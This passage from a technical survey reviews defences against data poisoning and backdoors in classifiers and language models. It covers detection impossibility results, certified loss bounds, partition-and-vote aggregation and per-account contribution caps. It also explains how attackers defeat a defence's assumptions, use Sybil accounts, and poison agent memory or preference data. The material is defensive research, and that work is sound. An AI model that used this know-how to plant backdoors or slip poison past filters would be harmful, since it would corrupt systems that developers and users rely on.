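In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that no detector can work without assumptions about the attack or the data. A backdoor is a behaviour that a trigger activates, and a model learns it the same way it learns any other pattern.

They demonstrated this with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged, so each picture still looked plausible and had the right label. A classifier trained on the altered dataset was more likely to predict "cat" when someone added a hat to a picture of something else.

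Some triggers exist without any attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and earlier researchers found that antlers push classifiers towards "deer" on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. It is hard to say why a detector should ignore these triggers if it should flag a hat that an attacker planted as one.

According to Khaddaj and colleagues, every defence makes an assumption, stated or not. Some assume that poisoned examples form a separate group in the model's internal representations; others assume that the trigger is small or that poison lowers accuracy on clean data. An attacker who knows the assumption can violate it. Text filters for instruction–response pairs, for example, did well when the poison repeated a sentence and badly when it did not.

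Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. A feature here is anything that an example either has or lacks, such as a hat. Let g(k) be the model's average score on examples with the feature when k such examples are in its training data. The feature's strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

or how much one more example adds. Another photograph of a rare dog breed helps the model a lot with that breed, while another photograph with grass in it changes little. The assumption compares features that occur in equally many examples and requires the trigger to be stronger than all the others by some margin.

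They justify this by arguing that an effective attack must have a strong trigger. The trigger has no effect on the model's output when there is no poison and determines it when all the poison is present, so the model's score must rise quickly somewhere in between. If a natural feature were stronger than the trigger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to flag the weaker one.

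With this assumption, they prove that the poisoned examples are the solution to a search problem, if they can estimate each example's effect on the model accurately enough. To estimate these effects, they trained 100,000 small classifiers for each attack, most of them on random halves of CIFAR-10. The exact search is too slow, so they used an approximate one. They then removed the 10% of examples with the highest scores (20% in one case) and retrained.

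The experiments covered eight attacks, with poison making up 1.5% to 10% of the data. Without a defence, accuracy on images with the trigger was between 11% and 76%. After the method removed part of the data, this accuracy was at least 83% in every case, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. But the method also discards a lot of clean data. When 1.5% of the images were poisoned and it removed 10%, at least 85% of the removed images were clean.

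The assumption failed for one attack. The models were trained on random halves of the dataset, which contained so many poisoned examples that adding one more made almost no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training on random samples of 30% instead solved the problem. But the researchers could diagnose it only because they knew which images they had poisoned, and a developer would not have that information.

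The method in this form also requires too much computation to use on a language model. If each fine-tuning run took ten minutes on one GPU, 100,000 runs would take almost two years.

### Later theorems about detection

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove a similar limit in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. They give the detector the training data and a complete description of what clean data looks like. It must decide whether the dataset contains a backdoor, whatever the type of clean data or backdoor, as long as clean and poisoned examples overlap by no more than a share β.

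If the number of possible examples is infinite, there is always some combination of data and attack for which the detector does no better than a coin flip. If the number is finite, call it X. To keep the error rate at α or below, the training set must then contain at least roughly

√(βX ln(1 / 2α)) examples.

If texts are 20 words long and drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000, there are X = 10^60 possible texts. With a β of 1% and an α of 5%, the developer would need about 10^29 examples. Collecting more clean data for comparison does not lower that number.

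This theorem applies only to detectors that must catch every possible attack. Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can work in specific scenarios, and a filter built to find repeated sentences is an example. They also criticise other researchers for testing defences almost exclusively on poisoned models, which hides how often a defence raises false alarms on clean ones.

A more recent theorem, from Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), limits attackers whose trigger is a rule instead of a fixed string. Such a rule lets the attacker produce a new trigger whenever the developer blocks an old one. Kaneko proves that if the rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples, it cannot be one that, like a cryptographic key, nobody else can work out.

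The proof relies on the fact that the model has to learn the rule from the poisoned examples. A defender who has the model's weights and the same number of examples, labelled as triggering or not, can run the same training and learn the rule too. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that was both effective and impossible to reconstruct.

The result does not contradict Khaddaj and colleagues, because it assumes the defender already has examples of the trigger at work. Kaneko says these examples usually come from deliberate attempts to break the model or from analysing an incident, and that the proof covers reconstructing a trigger, not detecting that one exists. The proof also requires the poisoned training inputs to resemble the inputs that later activate the behaviour, so it does not cover poison that affects a different type of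 request from those in the poisoned data.

### Limiting how much harm a missed example can do

If some poison will always get past a filter, a developer can ask how much damage it could do. A certified defence answers with a number that holds for any attack of a given size. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied developers who remove outliers and then train a simple classifier on what is left. Let ε be the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. For any choice of model parameters θ, the trained classifier's loss on new data is at most about

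(average loss of θ on clean data) + ε × (largest loss of θ on any example that the filter would accept).

Suppose a classifier with parameters θ has an average loss of 0.10 on clean data, and no example that passes the filter can give it a loss above 5. Then 3% poison can raise the trained classifier's loss to at most about 0.10 + 0.03 × 5 = 0.25. If a stricter filter lowers the largest possible loss to 2, the limit falls to 0.16. The filter only has to exclude the examples that could do the most harm, without identifying which examples are poison.

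The limit is approximate. It assumes that the dataset is large enough for training loss to match loss on new data, and that the filter doesn't remove much useful clean data.

For two image datasets, the researchers first assumed a filter that knew the true centre of each class. Even with 30% poison, they could guarantee error rates of no more than 7% and 10%, and none of their attacks pushed the error above 4%. On film reviews, 3% poison raised the error rate from 12% to 23%. Text has many more dimensions than these images, most of them irrelevant to the label, so an attacker can do more harm with data that doesn't look unusual.

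Real developers also have to set their filter using data that may contain poison. On one of the image datasets, an attack with 30% poison shifted a filter set this way and raised the error rate to 40%.

The guarantees apply to classifiers far simpler than a language model. They also bound the average loss, which an attack with a rare trigger may barely change.

### Voting among separately trained models

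*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) provides a separate guarantee for each prediction and works for neural networks. The developer divides the training data into groups, trains one model on each group, and lets the models vote on every new input. Adding or removing one example affects one group, so it can change at most one vote.

Levine and Feizi use a formula to assign each example to a group, so 15 poisoned pairs from one account could end up in 15 different groups and so affect 15 models. With crowdsourced data, the developer could instead assign whole accounts to groups, so that each account affects only one model however many poisoned pairs it submits.

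Suppose that 50 models, each trained on a separate group of contributors, vote 40 to 10 that a response is harmful. At worst, a hostile account moves one vote from the winning side to the losing side, which narrows the gap by two. Fourteen such accounts leave the vote at 26 to 24, and a fifteenth makes it 25 to 25. In general, if the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the result is safe against

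(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2 accounts, rounded down,

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. An attacker therefore needs 15 or 16 accounts, and it makes no difference how well they disguise the poison.

But the guarantee is based on the number of accounts, not people, so Sybil accounts weaken it. One person with accounts in 15 of the 40 groups that vote with the majority can change the result. If the developer assigns accounts to groups at random, the attacker would need about 23 accounts on average to reach 15 of those groups. Someone who can buy verified accounts online could get that many with little difficulty.

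The developer could put accounts that seem linked into the same group. Nobody would lose their job over a false match, so weak evidence is more usable here than in decisions about removal. However, an attacker might imitate honest contributors' devices or working hours to move those contributors between groups, which would violate the guarantee's assumption that nobody can influence where other people's data goes.

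The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model learns from only a fraction of the data. The table shows results on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. The guarantee is the number of changes that can be made to the training data with at least half of the test images still classified correctly. Levine and Feizi also tested a version for attackers who can change only labels, in which every model can use all the images but only its own group's labels.

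| Number of models | Accuracy, any change | Guarantee, any change | Accuracy, labels only | Guarantee, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 90.9% | 25 |
| 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 90.3% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 44.5% | None | 89.0% | 392 |

Using more models raises the highest possible guarantee, which is half their number, but it also makes each model worse. In the first version, the loss of accuracy soon outweighs the gain. The second version loses much less accuracy, which is encouraging for preference data when the crowd only labels prompts and responses supplied by the developer.

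Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, suggest that no other defence can do much better. They conjecture that if a task takes at least n clean examples to learn, a defence can tolerate at most some multiple of N/n poisoned examples in a dataset of N. For a task that takes 200 examples and a dataset of 10,000, N/n is 50. The intuition is that with 50 poisoned examples in the dataset, a random sample of 200 would contain one on average. They proved the conjecture for several simple tasks but not in general.

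If the conjecture holds, the way to improve the vote is to use models that learn from fewer examples. Wang and colleagues doubled the guarantee on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on a traffic-sign dataset, without losing accuracy, by training each model on altered copies of its images. Pre-trained language models already learn new tasks from little data, so voting may suit them better than image classifiers.

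Voting also makes additional clean data more useful. Clean data does little to dilute the poison when a developer fine-tunes a single model, but with voting, the developer can use it to form more groups, so the attacker has to corrupt more of them.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states that the guarantee also covers attacks with a trigger, if the trigger has no effect on models whose training data contains no poison. Natural triggers such as the tennis ball violate that condition.

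### From fixed answers to free text

Voting needs a short list of possible answers. If 50 language models are asked for advice, the clean ones may all write different texts, and then two poisoned models that write the same text win the vote.

*SMSR* (2026) measured this effect in AI agents with false entries in their stored memory. The attacker won 93.3% of 15 trials when the vote compared exact wording, because honest answers differed in phrasing and split the vote. When the vote compared each answer's verdict instead, the attacker won 37.8% of 450 trials.

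Voting on one token at a time keeps the list of options manageable, but each token depends on the ones before it. A guarantee for the tenth token assumes that the first nine stay the same, but an attacker might change the first. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026), the guarantee for a whole passage is therefore the lowest guarantee of any token in it.

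Ghitu and Wicker distinguish two goals. Stability means that poison cannot change any token of the response. This is often stricter than necessary, since a different opening word may be harmless. Validity means that poison cannot produce a particular harmful output. In the example with a vote of 40 to 10, an attacker needs 15 or 16 accounts to change the result, but 20 or 21 to win the vote for a third answer that no model chose.

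The largest test divided 50,000 examples of an assistant choosing among 150 software tools into 500 groups of 100, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on each group, and had the models vote on which tool to use. For the median request, an attacker would have had to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to change the winning tool. The vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. A single model trained on all 50,000 examples would probably do better than the vote.

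A response took 150 seconds on one GPU, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running all 500 models at once would remove the delay but not reduce the total computation. Adjusting only the last three layers of each model made the vote about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median guarantee to 163 examples. Choosing a tool is also more like answering a multiple-choice question than writing prose.

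The guarantees were much weaker for ordinary responses. Ghitu and Wicker divided Anthropic's preference data into 20 groups and trained models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. With a simple vote, they could guarantee that about the first six tokens of a response would stay the same if one example were changed, but on average less than one token if nine were changed. For a specified harmful response, the guarantee covered 20 to 25 tokens against one change and eight or nine tokens against nine changes. Published attacks on preference data have used thousands of poisoned comparisons, far more than nine.

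Voting did better against a real attack than these guarantees suggest. The researchers poisoned 10% of the preference data to make models insert content about a chosen subject, such as Tesla or immigration. In all 24 comparisons, the attack succeeded less often against the vote than against a single model. Where the single model was most vulnerable, voting cut the attack's success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%. One possible reason is that each of the 20 voting models saw only about a twentieth of the poisoned examples. The guarantees don't rule out a more successful attack, because 10% poison is enough to reach every group.

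### Capping each contributor's share

A cap on how much each account may contribute is simpler and requires no extra models. It raises the number of accounts an attacker needs, as in the earlier example of six colluders. No published study appears to have measured how a cap affects the success of poisoning in a language model, but the doses used in published attacks allow a rough estimate.

The table uses two doses from earlier, 20 poisoned instruction–response pairs and 2,100 poisoned preference labels. The last column gives the expected z for an account that submits only poison and reaches the cap, using the weak detector from the discussion of Sybil accounts.

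| Cap per account | Contributors needed for 10,000 items | Accounts needed for 20 poisoned pairs | Accounts needed for 2,100 poisoned labels | Expected z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,000 | 4 | 420 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 500 | 1 | 105 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 21 | 3.0 |

For preference labels, even a loose cap on each contributor's labels forces an attacker to control many accounts. For written pairs, a cap low enough to stop a lone saboteur would require more than 500 contributors, which would leave too little work from each one to judge and give the developer more newcomers to check. An attacker could also easily buy four accounts.

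If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples, the cap on each account should be a fixed number of items, not a percentage of the dataset. A one per cent cap would let a single account supply 100 pairs in a dataset of 10,000, but 10,000 pairs in a dataset of a million, which is many times the number that has worked in experiments.
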